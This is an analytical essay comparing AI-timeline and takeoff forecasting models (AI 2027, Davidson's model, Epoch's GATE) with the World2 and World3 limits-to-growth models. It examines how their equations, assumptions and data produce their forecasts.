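In some models of AI progress, the equations guarantee unlimited growth. The clearest example is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the model to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. With a superhuman coder, a company could use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

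The model starts with the 15-minute time horizon of the AI system Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured at 80 percent success, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent. Both gave most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth.

Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The first doubling takes T₀, the next T₀(1 − α), the one after that T₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding these up gives

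> time for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T₀ ÷ α. With 4.5 months and 10 percent, every possible doubling fits within 45 months. Written as a function of time, the horizon is

> H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon and t is the time since the start. With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The expression in brackets falls to zero after 45 months, and a negative power of a number approaching zero grows without bound. H₀ affects the height of the curve before that point but has no influence on when the curve becomes infinite.

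The table shows how long the trend takes to reach a horizon of ten working years (2,000 hours each), which Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need. It leaves out any speed-up of research by AI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

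Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast date by more than 13 years on the steady trend but by only 8 months on the accelerating one. The required horizon also matters much less on the accelerating trend. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, one eightieth of Lifland's figure. That difference shifts the date by 28 months on the steady trend and by less than 8 on the accelerating one.

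In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected most to this property. The model assigned no uncertainty to α, although α was among the most important inputs. The formula gave a complex number for a date in 2030 because the curve had reached infinity by then.

titotal also described a test by a Reddit user, who ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The two results differ because fewer than half of the runs use the accelerating trend. Those runs still finish within a few years, which keeps the peak in place, but the median also depends on slower runs. The equation therefore fixed the early part of the forecast, not the whole of it.

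Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons to expect acceleration. The doubling time in METR's data had recently shortened, and they thought that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal answered that a faster but steady trend, or a temporary jump, would explain the recent data equally well. He also doubted that long tasks get easier for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks. Neither of Lifland and Jurkovic's reasons gives a value for α or implies that the horizon becomes infinite.

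### Why the modellers expect horizons to outgrow any bound

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) defends the infinite horizon. It measures a task by the time people need for it, not by the number of steps or absolute difficulty. An AI with an infinite horizon would have to succeed often enough at every task people can do, however long it takes them, and at least as quickly and cheaply as they do, but it would not have to solve unlimited problems. If a superintelligence that can do this arrives at a finite level of effective compute, the horizon becomes infinite at that level.

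To test the idea, Lifland imagined human coders working at 100 times normal speed. Suppose they can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and can tell when one has worked. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 87 percent of the time, which is above the model's 80 percent threshold. The argument covers tasks of every length only if the chance per attempt stays above about 1.6 percent as tasks get longer. Lifland is unsure how success rates would change for very long tasks, but the exercise made him more inclined to expect infinite horizons.

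A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon would always be finite, even if it reached 10,000 years. The modellers consider a finite horizon a real possibility, but less likely than an infinite one. They also expect acceleration because long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up a project and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that improves at these skills therefore improves at all long tasks together.

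They reply that the user in the nanosecond test changed one input and should have changed two, because on their theory the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. A system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be 36 doublings further back on the same curve, where a doubling takes more than 16 years under the 10 percent rule. The infinite horizon would then be about 163 years away. This answers the objection to the theory, but the published program took the starting horizon and the doubling time as unrelated inputs, so users could easily combine them in ways that the theory rules out.

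The exact form of the curve has less support. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be without first checking what his estimates implied for the model. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, whereas the formula starts it at 15 minutes. He concluded that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons, but he found no better function that was similarly simple, so he kept it.

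Suppose instead that doublings take a steady 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working month, and that after that, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Reaching one month takes 42 months, and all later doublings together take another 45. The horizon still becomes infinite, as the theory requires, but after more than seven years instead of less than four. The date therefore depends on when the doublings start to shorten, which the modellers chose for simplicity.

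A revision in May 2025 added uncertainty about α and let the acceleration begin later in some runs. The December model measures the difficulty of each doubling in effective compute, so the date comes later if compute or algorithms improve more slowly. In the median case, each doubling now requires 92 percent as much progress as the one before, instead of 90 percent. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and progress stayed steady, the horizon would become infinite at 56 months.

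The modellers also corrected an error in how they phased in AI's help with research. They meant AI to multiply the speed of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between those points, the program used a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029.

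METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the factor for successive doublings in the December model could still move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

More recent results may favour acceleration. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on software engineering, claims that horizons at 50 percent success are already well into superexponential growth. Even if that is right, horizons need not be heading for infinity, because titotal fitted the earlier data equally well with an accelerating curve that stays finite.

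### The Full Takeoff Model step by step

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has no infinite horizon. It links computation, automation and investment in a loop:

1. The user sets the training requirement for full automation, which is 10³⁶ operations in Davidson's best guess.
2. The user sets the effective FLOP gap, Davidson's name for the ratio between that requirement and the one for the easiest 20 percent of tasks. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic that computers do.) His ratio of 10,000 puts the requirement for 20 percent at 10³². The program works out the requirements for other shares from these two numbers.
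3. Spending and research improve hardware and algorithms. Once a training run is large enough for a further share of tasks, and there is enough compute to run the resulting AI, the AI takes over those tasks. The people who did them move at once to tasks that AI cannot do.
4. When AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its value and investment accelerates.
5. The extra money pays for more chips and research, and AI does a growing part of the research itself. Effective compute rises faster, which automates more tasks and returns the model to step 3.

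With Davidson's original settings, AI can do 20 percent of tasks by about 2036 and all of them by 2040. These dates depend heavily on the wake-up, which speeds up everything after it. The computation needed for the first 6 percent of tasks is therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, but the user never enters it directly.

### Harder full automation, earlier investment

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks will need far more reinforcement learning than Davidson assumed, so she raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹. Her view of the easiest 20 percent of tasks hasn't changed, so she also raises the gap from 10,000 to 10 million to keep their requirement at 10³². The model then makes the investment wake-up happen about two and a half years earlier, even though nothing in her reasoning suggests that the easiest tasks have become easier.

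The cause is the formula for the other requirements. The program takes the seventh root of the gap as its unit, so a gap of 10,000 gives a unit of 3.7 and a gap of 10 million gives a unit of 10. It then divides the requirement for full automation by the unit raised to some power:

| Share of tasks | Power of the unit | Davidson's best guess | After the change, Davidson's formula | After the change, revised formula |
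|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 50 percent | 4 | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 20 percent | 7 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 percent | 8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5 percent | 9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

The last three columns give powers of ten, so 36 means 10³⁶ operations. In Davidson's formula, if the requirement for 20 percent of tasks stays fixed, raising the requirements for larger shares lowers those for smaller shares. The requirement for 6 percent of tasks falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, so investors wake up sooner. This can happen even when the forecaster also raises the requirement for 20 percent.

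The critic who found this wrote the revised formula in the last column. It sets the requirements below 20 percent as fixed fractions of the 20 percent requirement, and the 50 percent requirement as a weighted average of those for 20 and 100 percent. The formula closely reproduces Davidson's best guess, but with it the forecaster's change no longer affects the wake-up. Takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6, partly because tasks in the middle of the range now need more computation.

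Narrowing the gap also causes trouble. Suppose that 10³² operations are enough for 20 percent of tasks, and that an algorithmic trick would then let AI do the rest. The gap is close to 1, and so is its seventh root. In Davidson's formula, the easiest tasks now need almost as much computation as the hardest, so AI automates hardly anything until it can automate everything. Compared with his best guess, the wake-up comes three years later and AGI only slightly more than a year earlier. With the revised formula, the wake-up date doesn't change and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier.

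Davidson offered a reason for linking the two ends of the range. How widely tasks vary in difficulty above 20 percent might suggest how widely they vary below it. The revised formula excludes this reasonable hypothesis by treating the two ranges as unrelated.

But the forecaster in the example had a specific reason to change only the top, and she can't do that in the original model. The formula also fits poorly with Davidson's own expectations. He thought the gap between 1 and 20 percent of tasks would be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20 and 100 percent. With his best-guess inputs, the formula makes the lower gap less than a hundredfold and the upper one ten-thousandfold. The formula seems to have been chosen at least as much for convenience as for any theory about tasks.

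### Telling a theory from a side effect

An assumption can reasonably determine a result if the modellers state it, have reasons for it other than the result, and let users replace it. Overshoot in World3 largely meets this standard. Meadows and colleagues argued openly for finite limits and long delays, and overshoot doesn't depend on the exact curves they drew. The infinite horizon also meets it, at least in the December model, where users can choose an ordinary exponential instead. Readers who reject either theory are then disagreeing about how the world works.

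The 45-month deadline and the early wake-up do not meet that standard. Nobody had argued that doublings must shorten by a constant 10 percent from 2025 on, or that harder final tasks make the first ones easier. Both results changed when someone replaced the formula with another that fit the same theory. Rerunning a model with such an alternative is a good way to find a formula's side effects, which Monte Carlo runs of the original formula cannot reveal.

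A model's general lessons can also include side effects of its equations. One of Davidson's main conclusions was that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. This follows directly in his model, because a larger gap with the same final requirement lowers the requirements for all the other tasks, so automation, investment and AI research all start sooner.

Applying the conclusion to the real world requires assuming that whatever slows takeoff causes no delay elsewhere, which could easily be false. If takeoff is slow because some tasks resist automation, AI labour may also be a poor substitute for the human researchers who still do those tasks. Companies may then only want systems that are very cheap to run, which limits how far they can reduce training by accepting higher running costs. The critic entered a larger gap along with these two changes, kept the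 difficulty of AGI the same, and got a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

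## How people, prices and governments respond

An adaptive response is a change in prices, technology, behaviour or policy that the modelled trend causes. World3 includes a few, such as industry moving capital into extraction as ores get poorer. But the model has no prices, and its standard run includes no substitution for scarce metals and no new laws against pollution. Meadows's team entered such changes by hand, usually as a single step. Critics objected that technology improves continually, and that a model without continual improvement was bound to collapse.

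### Steady progress in the world models

Some critics changed the models to see whether collapse would still follow. In a 1972 article in *Science*, Boyd gave World2 a technology variable that grew over time and eased the pressure on resources and the environment. His run ended in rising living standards instead of collapse. Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries, writing in *Nature* the same year, added social feedback, so that people reacted as conditions got worse, and also got a more hopeful result. Cole and Curnow worked with a group at the University of Sussex that published the critique *Models of Doom* in 1973. They let resources and pollution control improve steadily every year, and found that fast enough improvement postponed the collapse indefinitely.

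When the supply of resources is fixed, arithmetic helps explain why steady improvement does so much more than a single large step. The standard run has a 250-year supply of resources, and in the earlier example industry grows 4 percent a year. If industry needs 1 percent less material per unit of output each year, its use of resources grows by 3 percent a year instead of 4.

| Yearly fall in material needed per unit of output | Growth in resource use | Lifetime of a 250-year supply |
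|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 4 percent | 60 years |
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 71 years |
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 90 years |
| 3 percent | 1 percent | 125 years |
| 4 percent | 0 percent | 250 years |
| 5 percent | −1 percent | unlimited |

Doubling the supply once would add only 16 years. In the last row the supply never runs out, because use shrinks by 1 percent a year and all future use adds up to 100 years of use at today's rate. But after a century of such progress, each unit of output would need less than 1 percent of the material it needs now. Whether that is possible depends on the product, and can't be determined by running a world model.

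The Meadows team replied that it had simulated technology policies itself, and that responses come late and use capital. They slow industrial growth if that capital comes out of investment. In the earlier example of 1,000 units of capital, diverting 5 percent of output from investment to pollution control cuts growth from 2.4 percent a year to 0.8 percent, and diverting about 7.5 percent stops it. If the diverted output comes out of consumption instead, industry grows as before.

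A late response can do more damage. In the earlier example of 3 percent growth and a 20-year delay, industry ended up 82 percent too large. Suppose pollution is also 82 percent above a safe level when controls begin to work. If the controls cut pollution per unit of output by 5 percent a year while industry keeps growing at 3 percent, total pollution falls by 2 percent a year and takes another 30 years to return to the safe level.

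The critics had shown that the collapse depends on leaving out continual progress, though the team fairly objected that progress takes resources and time. Boyd, and Cole and Curnow, also modelled progress as a trend that would continue whether or not anything was scarce, rather than as a response to scarcity. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined two modifications of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated its value as a policy tool.

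### How much progress is enough

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had criticised the world models in 1973, returned to them when the team published an updated edition, *Beyond the Limits*. In *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), he worked out from the computer program what had changed. The new edition let industry invest capital in pollution control, but it still had no continuing technical progress. He asked how much progress it would take to keep living standards from falling.

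His simplified economy produces output from labour, capital, land and natural resources. Land is fixed, and each year the economy uses up a constant fraction of the resources that remain. Living standards hold steady if

> technical progress = (land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of land and resources, 10 percent each in his example. With population growth of 1 percent a year and depletion of 0.5 percent, the break-even rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25 percent a year. In his equation, output per person falls by about 0.3 percent a year without technological progress and rises by about 0.9 percent with progress of 1 percent. Historical rates of progress in developed countries were between 1 and 2 percent, so technology would easily offset the effects of population growth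 and depletion.

This result depends on how easily other inputs can replace resources. Nordhaus used a production function in which the resource share stays at 10 percent however scarce resources become. He calls an input essential if each unit of output needs some minimum amount of it. If resources are essential and keep shrinking, their share rises towards 100 percent. By the same formula, the break-even rate then rises to 1.5 percent a year, in the middle of the historical range. Progress of 2 percent a year would still raise living standards in the long run, but 1 percent would not.

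Pollution can set a harder limit. Nordhaus considered a pollutant that builds up in fixed proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above a threshold. Only technology that reduces pollution per unit of output can raise this limit, because general progress increases pollution along with output. He used carbon dioxide as an example. If doubling its concentration were catastrophic and nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output, the world economy could grow only slightly beyond its size at the time. He did not claim that either condition was true.

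He estimated the drag on actual growth by comparing a world with limited resources to one in which they stay plentiful at 1980 prices. Between 1980 and 2050, the limits would slow growth in output per person by 0.31 percentage points a year, from 1.6 percent to 1.29 percent. Output in 2050 would be about 19 percent lower than with plentiful resources. Half of the slowdown came from energy, and the rest from land, other minerals, local pollution and global warming. He called the figures extremely tentative and noted that they left out deforestation and other ecological damage.

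Nordhaus also tested for scarcity by comparing mineral prices with wages. If minerals were running short, they should have become more expensive relative to labour. Instead, the prices of oil and coal relative to wages fell by a factor of five or more between 1880 and 1970, and most metals also became cheaper over the century. After 1970 many of these prices levelled off or rose, and standing timber had become more expensive since 1910. This record is evidence that markets and technology had coped with scarcity for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about clean air or a stable climate, which nobody owns or sells. Without a price to discourage pollution, governments have to act, and Nordhaus thought they often did so badly.

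His comparison is more useful than an argument about whether people adapt at all, because it gives a rate that progress has to exceed. But his equation assumes that progress is constant and costs nothing. It leaves out the need for people to notice a shortage, decide how to respond and find the money.

### A model that decides how much to invest

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, released in March 2025, spending on AI depends on what the spending will achieve. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a loop that runs from investment to compute, automation and output, and back to investment.

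In the model, a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker for the whole world, divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner aims to make the average household as well off as possible over time. By default the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows in advance how much computation it will take to automate each further share of tasks, and there are no separate investors who have to guess.

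An equation like Davidson's describes how research improves hardware and software, with progress slowing as technology approaches its physical limits. Hardware improvements apply only to new chips, while software improvements make every existing chip more useful. About 30 percent of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

Buying many chips quickly is expensive, because suppliers have to build factories and find specialised equipment. The model represents this with an adjustment cost. If the time constant in the equation is one year,

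> yearly cost = replacement value of existing chips × ((1 + x)^χ − 1) ÷ χ

where x is the yearly addition as a fraction of the existing stock and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The paper considers values of χ above 2. Suppose it is 3. Adding a tenth to the stock costs 11 percent of the stock's value, only slightly more than the chips would cost without the friction. Adding as many chips as already exist costs 2.3 times the stock's value, and adding nine times as many costs 333 times its value, or 37 times the ordinary price per chip. The planner can therefore respond quickly, but pays heavily for it.

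Some of the compute goes into training AI systems and the rest into running them. Below a threshold, extra training automates no new tasks. Above it, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. If full automation takes 10,000 times the compute at the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Running a system for longer can partly replace training. In the paper's example, a hundredfold increase in computation per task has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training. The compute left for running AI on a task determines how many "digital workers" do it.

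### Why the remaining tasks matter

Human and digital workers then combine with capital to produce output. Tasks in GATE complement one another, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. Economists call the resulting limit on growth a Baumol effect. The table shows how much the economy's effective labour could rise, compared with an economy that has no automation, if AI supplied unlimited labour for the automated tasks. The figures come from the model's production equation with the default substitution parameter of −0.65.

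| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers do not move |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50 percent | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90 percent | 345 times | 35 times |

Even unlimited AI labour raises output only modestly while people still do most tasks, but the maximum gain rises steeply as the economy nears full automation. By default, GATE lets displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. In the optional version they cannot move at all, an assumption the paper calls extremely conservative. Higher output then gives the planner more to invest, and the cycle repeats.

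### Growth of 23 percent in 2027

With default settings, the world economy in GATE grows by 23 percent in 2027. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI article, confirms that the model produces this figure but calls it extremely unlikely to prove correct. World growth has recently averaged about 3 percent a year, according to the model's launch announcement, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025). Growth of 23 percent a year would double the economy in less than three and a half years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent.

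The investment figures are just as far from experience. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. By comparison, the $500 billion plan for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, was among the largest commitments at the time. They explain the difference by how much automation could be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of their work. If full automation were worth that whole amount, bringing it forward by six months would repay the $25 trillion, before counting any growth in output.

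That reasoning makes sense for GATE's planner, who knows from the start that full automation will come, what it will require and what it will return. The planner therefore spends before AI has produced much. In Davidson's model, investors recognize AI's potential only once it can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks.

Epoch AI built three optional changes to make the model more realistic. An "R&D wedge" reduces investment in research, because companies cannot capture all the benefits of their research. A second change makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go, and a third stops workers from moving between tasks. Potlogea and Ho tested a version in which the planner initially considers it equally likely that AI can automate at most 30 percent of tasks or all of them. Combined with the R&D wedge, this uncertainty cut initial investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent,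 while the wedge alone hardly changed it.

With all three changes, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and still passes 30 percent around full automation. This shows that fast growth does not depend on perfect foresight alone. But in every version enough compute eventually automates everything, so the planner's doubts are always mistaken. No version includes a world where automation really stops at 30 percent, as the planner worries it might.

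Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the gap is at least as much evidence against the model. Investors may expect taxes, regulation or expensive robots, or may doubt that AI will ever do every task, and Potlogea and Ho grant that investors may see something GATE lacks. They also warn that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks could end up forcing the growth rate they wanted. Critics of World3 faced the same danger, since they could add progress to the model until it no longer produced a collapse.

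### Objections from both sides

The reviewers disagreed about the direction of GATE's errors. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought its projections were far too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he argued that the model's assumptions in effect leave out AI that works faster or better than any human. Such an AI might speed up research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation.

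The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin thought the opposite. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode, they put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Output in nearly every sector would have to rise at about that rate, including mining and cleaning in poor countries. They also objected that the curve linking compute to automation has little justification, although everything later in the model depends on it. GATE also uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, so in the model hedge trimming and bus driving complement each other as much as washing and cutting hair do.

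Another reviewer, whose comments Epoch AI also published, doubted that this elasticity would stay constant. AI that now helps experienced workers by doing routine tasks might later replace or supervise them. The reviewer also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and the harms of AI development, such as political instability and the loss of control over weapons. GATE's research wedge covers only the benefits of research that companies fail to capture. Companies also do not suffer all of these harms themselves, so they may still invest more than is good for society.

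A reader commenting on the blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* argues that GATE in effect has a single consumer good, so people in the model keep buying more of whatever AI makes cheaply. In reality, they might soon have enough of it and spend their money on things that AI improves slowly. That would hold back growth even if all the tasks behind the single good were easy to automate.

Because a planner makes every decision, the model also has no wages, interest rates or other market prices. It can show what a well-informed planner might choose for the world, but not how a company reacts to expensive electricity or a worker to a lower wage. Epoch AI tells users to treat the results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and calls the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. Potlogea and Ho cite criticism from both sides as a reason to take the model seriously,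 but this is weak support because the errors from leaving out a software breakthrough and a regulator may not cancel out.

A model can therefore understate or overstate how people respond. In the standard run, people do almost nothing as resources run out, while in GATE the world devotes a quarter of its output to AI in the first year because the model assumes perfect foresight through the last year.

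### Responses that take longer than the takeoff

None of the AI models described so far has a term in its equations for a regulator, a public campaign or a company that decides to stop. GATE's users can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware, but the user decides when this happens, as with World3's switches. *On Not Feeling the AGI* calls regulatory, legal and social frictions the most important omission, because they largely determine what to expect if there is no takeoff.

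The earlier formula for overshoot gives a rough estimate of the effect of a slow political response. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, as in Davidson's slower case, a one-year delay takes it to five times the level at which a government would want to act. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same delay takes it to 100 times that level. Governments may react sooner to AI than to pollution, but they would have to react much sooner to keep the overshoot as small.

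A voluntary pause is harder to represent, because its effect depends on which activities stop and which companies take part. Suppose every leading company stops training for six months but keeps buying chips and improving algorithms. If effective compute still grows fivefold a year, the companies can restart with about 2.2 times as much as they had when they stopped, and may soon make up the lost time. A pause that also stops research and chip purchases delays everything by roughly its full length. If only the leader pauses and its nearest rival is three months behind, a six-month pause delays the most advanced systems by three months at most. A model that represents a pause as a single on/off switch would leave out these differences.

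Chips and electricity can run short without anyone deciding to restrict them. GATE's adjustment costs account for part of this problem, but GATE lists power supply among the constraints it does not yet model properly. It cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip factories, so a factory started at the beginning of a takeoff lasting less than a year would open after the takeoff had ended. Higher prices could still move existing chips from other uses to AI.

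Researchers can also work around a shortage. Suppose that effective compute grows fivefold a year because hardware doubles and algorithms improve 2.5-fold. Crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap then takes nearly six years. If a chip shortage stops hardware growth and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, it takes ten years. If companies respond to the shortage by putting more effort into algorithms, and this raises the improvement to 3.5-fold a year, it takes a little over seven. The extra effort makes up for more than half of the delay. How well this would work depends on how far labour can replace experiments.

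In GATE, spending can move from hardware to software and the timing of automation responds to incentives, but the order in which tasks are automated is fixed in advance. Economists who study directed technical change have found that research often responds to wages and prices. High wages in one occupation, for example, could encourage companies to automate it before work that is easier to automate but pays less. GATE cannot represent this effect because it has no wages.

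Some of these omissions make the models forecast AI progress that is too fast, but others may make it too slow. Governments that fear falling behind may subsidise chips and power, and companies may overspend if they expect the winner to take most of the market. Including only the responses that slow AI down, or only those that speed it up, would bias a model's forecasts.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

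AI Futures Project deals with part of the problem by making its later forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption excludes regulation, voluntary pauses and successful public opposition. It presumably keeps limits on how fast factories can make chips, but it is less clear whether it excludes the delay when a finished data centre is waiting for a permit to connect to the grid.

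The condition lets the group concentrate on technology, which its model is about, but it changes what the dates mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of full coding automation by 2030 if nobody slows down. She also sees a 30 percent chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to rule out that date. If the two are independent, the overall chance of full coding automation by 2030 is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent. Anyone planning around the date needs this overall chance, but the model gives only the 50 percent figure.

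The standard run similarly described what would happen if growth trends continued unchanged. This condition made the 1972 projection worse, because it excluded the efforts people might make to avoid a collapse. In AI forecasts, a similar condition leads to earlier dates because it excludes people's efforts to delay AI.

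## Precise outputs from weak data

A computer program draws an equally smooth curve whether its inputs are measurements or guesses, so critics of both sets of models have asked where the inputs and equations came from. The best-known criticism of this kind is Nordhaus's "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973), a review of World2 as Forrester described it in his book *World Dynamics*.

### Nordhaus against Forrester

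Nordhaus mainly objected that Forrester had invented his model without looking at evidence. World2 has 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships, and Nordhaus claimed that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or earlier research (quoted in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems*, 2018). In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), he said that until someone tested the model, it could equally well describe an ant colony or life on Mars.

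He also objected to particular assumptions. In his reading, World2 makes population grow faster as people get richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. The model has no technological change, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. People and companies in the model do not react when resources run short. One equation implies that twice as many blast furnaces and ore fields would produce four times as much pig iron. He also thought that projecting all this to the end of the twenty-first century showed a lack of humility.

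Forrester told Oltmans that every point in the review rested on an error, such as mistaking a function for its derivative, misreading units or attributing variables to the book that it did not contain. Forrester, Low and Mass replied in full in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974).

### Birth rates and income

Nordhaus tested the population equation by plotting birth rates in several countries against their national product. On the same graph he drew a curve he called Forrester's assumption, which showed how population in World2 responds to rising non-food consumption when crowding, pollution and food per person stay constant. The curve sloped in the opposite direction from the data.

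Forrester and colleagues answered that the other conditions do not stay constant in real countries. Suppose, for illustration, that

> population growth in percent = 2 + 0.5 × income − 1 × crowding

and that income and crowding both start at 1, so population grows by 1.5 percent a year. If income doubles and nothing else changes, growth rises to 2 percent. If crowding doubles as well, growth falls to 1 percent. A graph of growth against income would then slope downwards, even though income on its own pushes growth up.

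When Forrester's team ran the complete model, birth rates fell as national product rose, roughly as they do in the data. Myrtveit's *The World Model Controversy* (2005) rechecked this and agreed, according to Resilience.

This reply rebuts Nordhaus's test but does not answer his objection. A simpler formula, growth = 2 − 0.5 × income, fits the illustrative figures just as well, giving 1.5 percent at the start and 1 percent after income doubles. But if income doubles without more crowding, the earlier formula gives 2 percent and the simpler one gives 1 percent. If the simpler formula is closer to the truth, affluence itself slows population growth, whereas under the earlier one growth slows only when crowding or other pressures get worse. A model run that broadly matches past birth rates cannot show which formula is closer.

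Nordhaus also overstated how much this point mattered. He told Oltmans that with a stable or slowly shrinking population, his simplified version of the model produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen. But when Thissen held population constant in his tests, capital and resources followed almost the same paths as before. Fewer people would have shared the output, but the resources would still have run down. Nordhaus thought World3 probably made the same mistake about population, but in that model families do get smaller as incomes rise, after a delay.

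### Technology, prices and scale

Forrester also had an answer on technology. He told Oltmans that capital in World2 includes education and research results, because knowledge, like machinery, helps produce more of itself and decays unless people renew it. The combined stock raises living standards, makes further investment more efficient and increases farm yields.

So he had not forgotten technology, and Nordhaus's point holds only in a narrower form. None of these three effects reduces the material or pollution per unit of output, which is the kind of progress that matters most in a model of limits. Knowledge also differs from machinery because any number of factories can use the same design at once.

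Forrester replied that prices determine who gets a scarce resource but cannot create more of it. World2 already includes the extra effort of extracting poorer ore, and he expected adding money and prices to make the model less stable. His reply addresses the extra effort that scarcity requires but not Nordhaus's complaint that companies faced with high prices would recycle or switch to something else.

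The objection about pig iron is harder to judge. Ugo Bardi, the chemist who wrote the Resilience article, argues that Nordhaus looked at one equation in isolation and never showed that the whole model behaves so oddly. That defence works for birth rates, but less well here. In Thissen's two-equation summary of World3, investment is proportional to capital multiplied by resources, so doubling both does quadruple investment. This is less absurd than it sounds, because "resources" in those equations means whatever remains of the original supply. When more remains, the ore is easier to extract, but there are no more ore fields. Twice as many machines working much better ore could well produce four times as much.

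Nordhaus's subtitle overstated the lack of data. Forrester had compared his model's curves with history from 1900 to 1970, and in *Models of Doom* the Sussex group found some of the world models' data inadequate but did not claim that there were none. In 1992 Nordhaus himself wrote, as Resilience points out, that the Limits team seemed to have calibrated some equations to data. Calibration means adjusting constants until a model reproduces known facts. Nobody had attempted statistical estimation, which would also have given a margin of error for each relationship.

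Matching history is much weaker evidence for World2 than matching the planets' orbits is for Newton's law of gravity. World2 has dozens of adjustable values and a single history to match, most of it steady growth. Bardi compares Forrester to Newton, who proposed his law first and fitted its constant afterwards, but that law has only one constant and accounts for the orbits of all the planets.

### From a table of guesses to a smooth curve

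World3 stores many of its relationships as tables. The modellers enter a few points, and the program fills in the values between them. As an invented example, suppose they think pollution at 30 times its 1970 level would cut life expectancy by 5 percent, and at 40 times by 10 percent. At 35 times, the program takes the value halfway between and multiplies life expectancy by 0.925. A life expectancy that would otherwise be 60 years becomes 55.5 years.

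The modellers might believe that the true loss at that level could be anywhere from nothing to 15 percent, which would mean a lifespan of between 51 and 60 years. The table can't record this range, so the program treats 55.5 as a measured value when it calculates deaths, population and the demand for food. Stocks change gradually because each one carries over most of its value from the previous year, so the printed curves are smooth even where the tables behind them are rough guesses.

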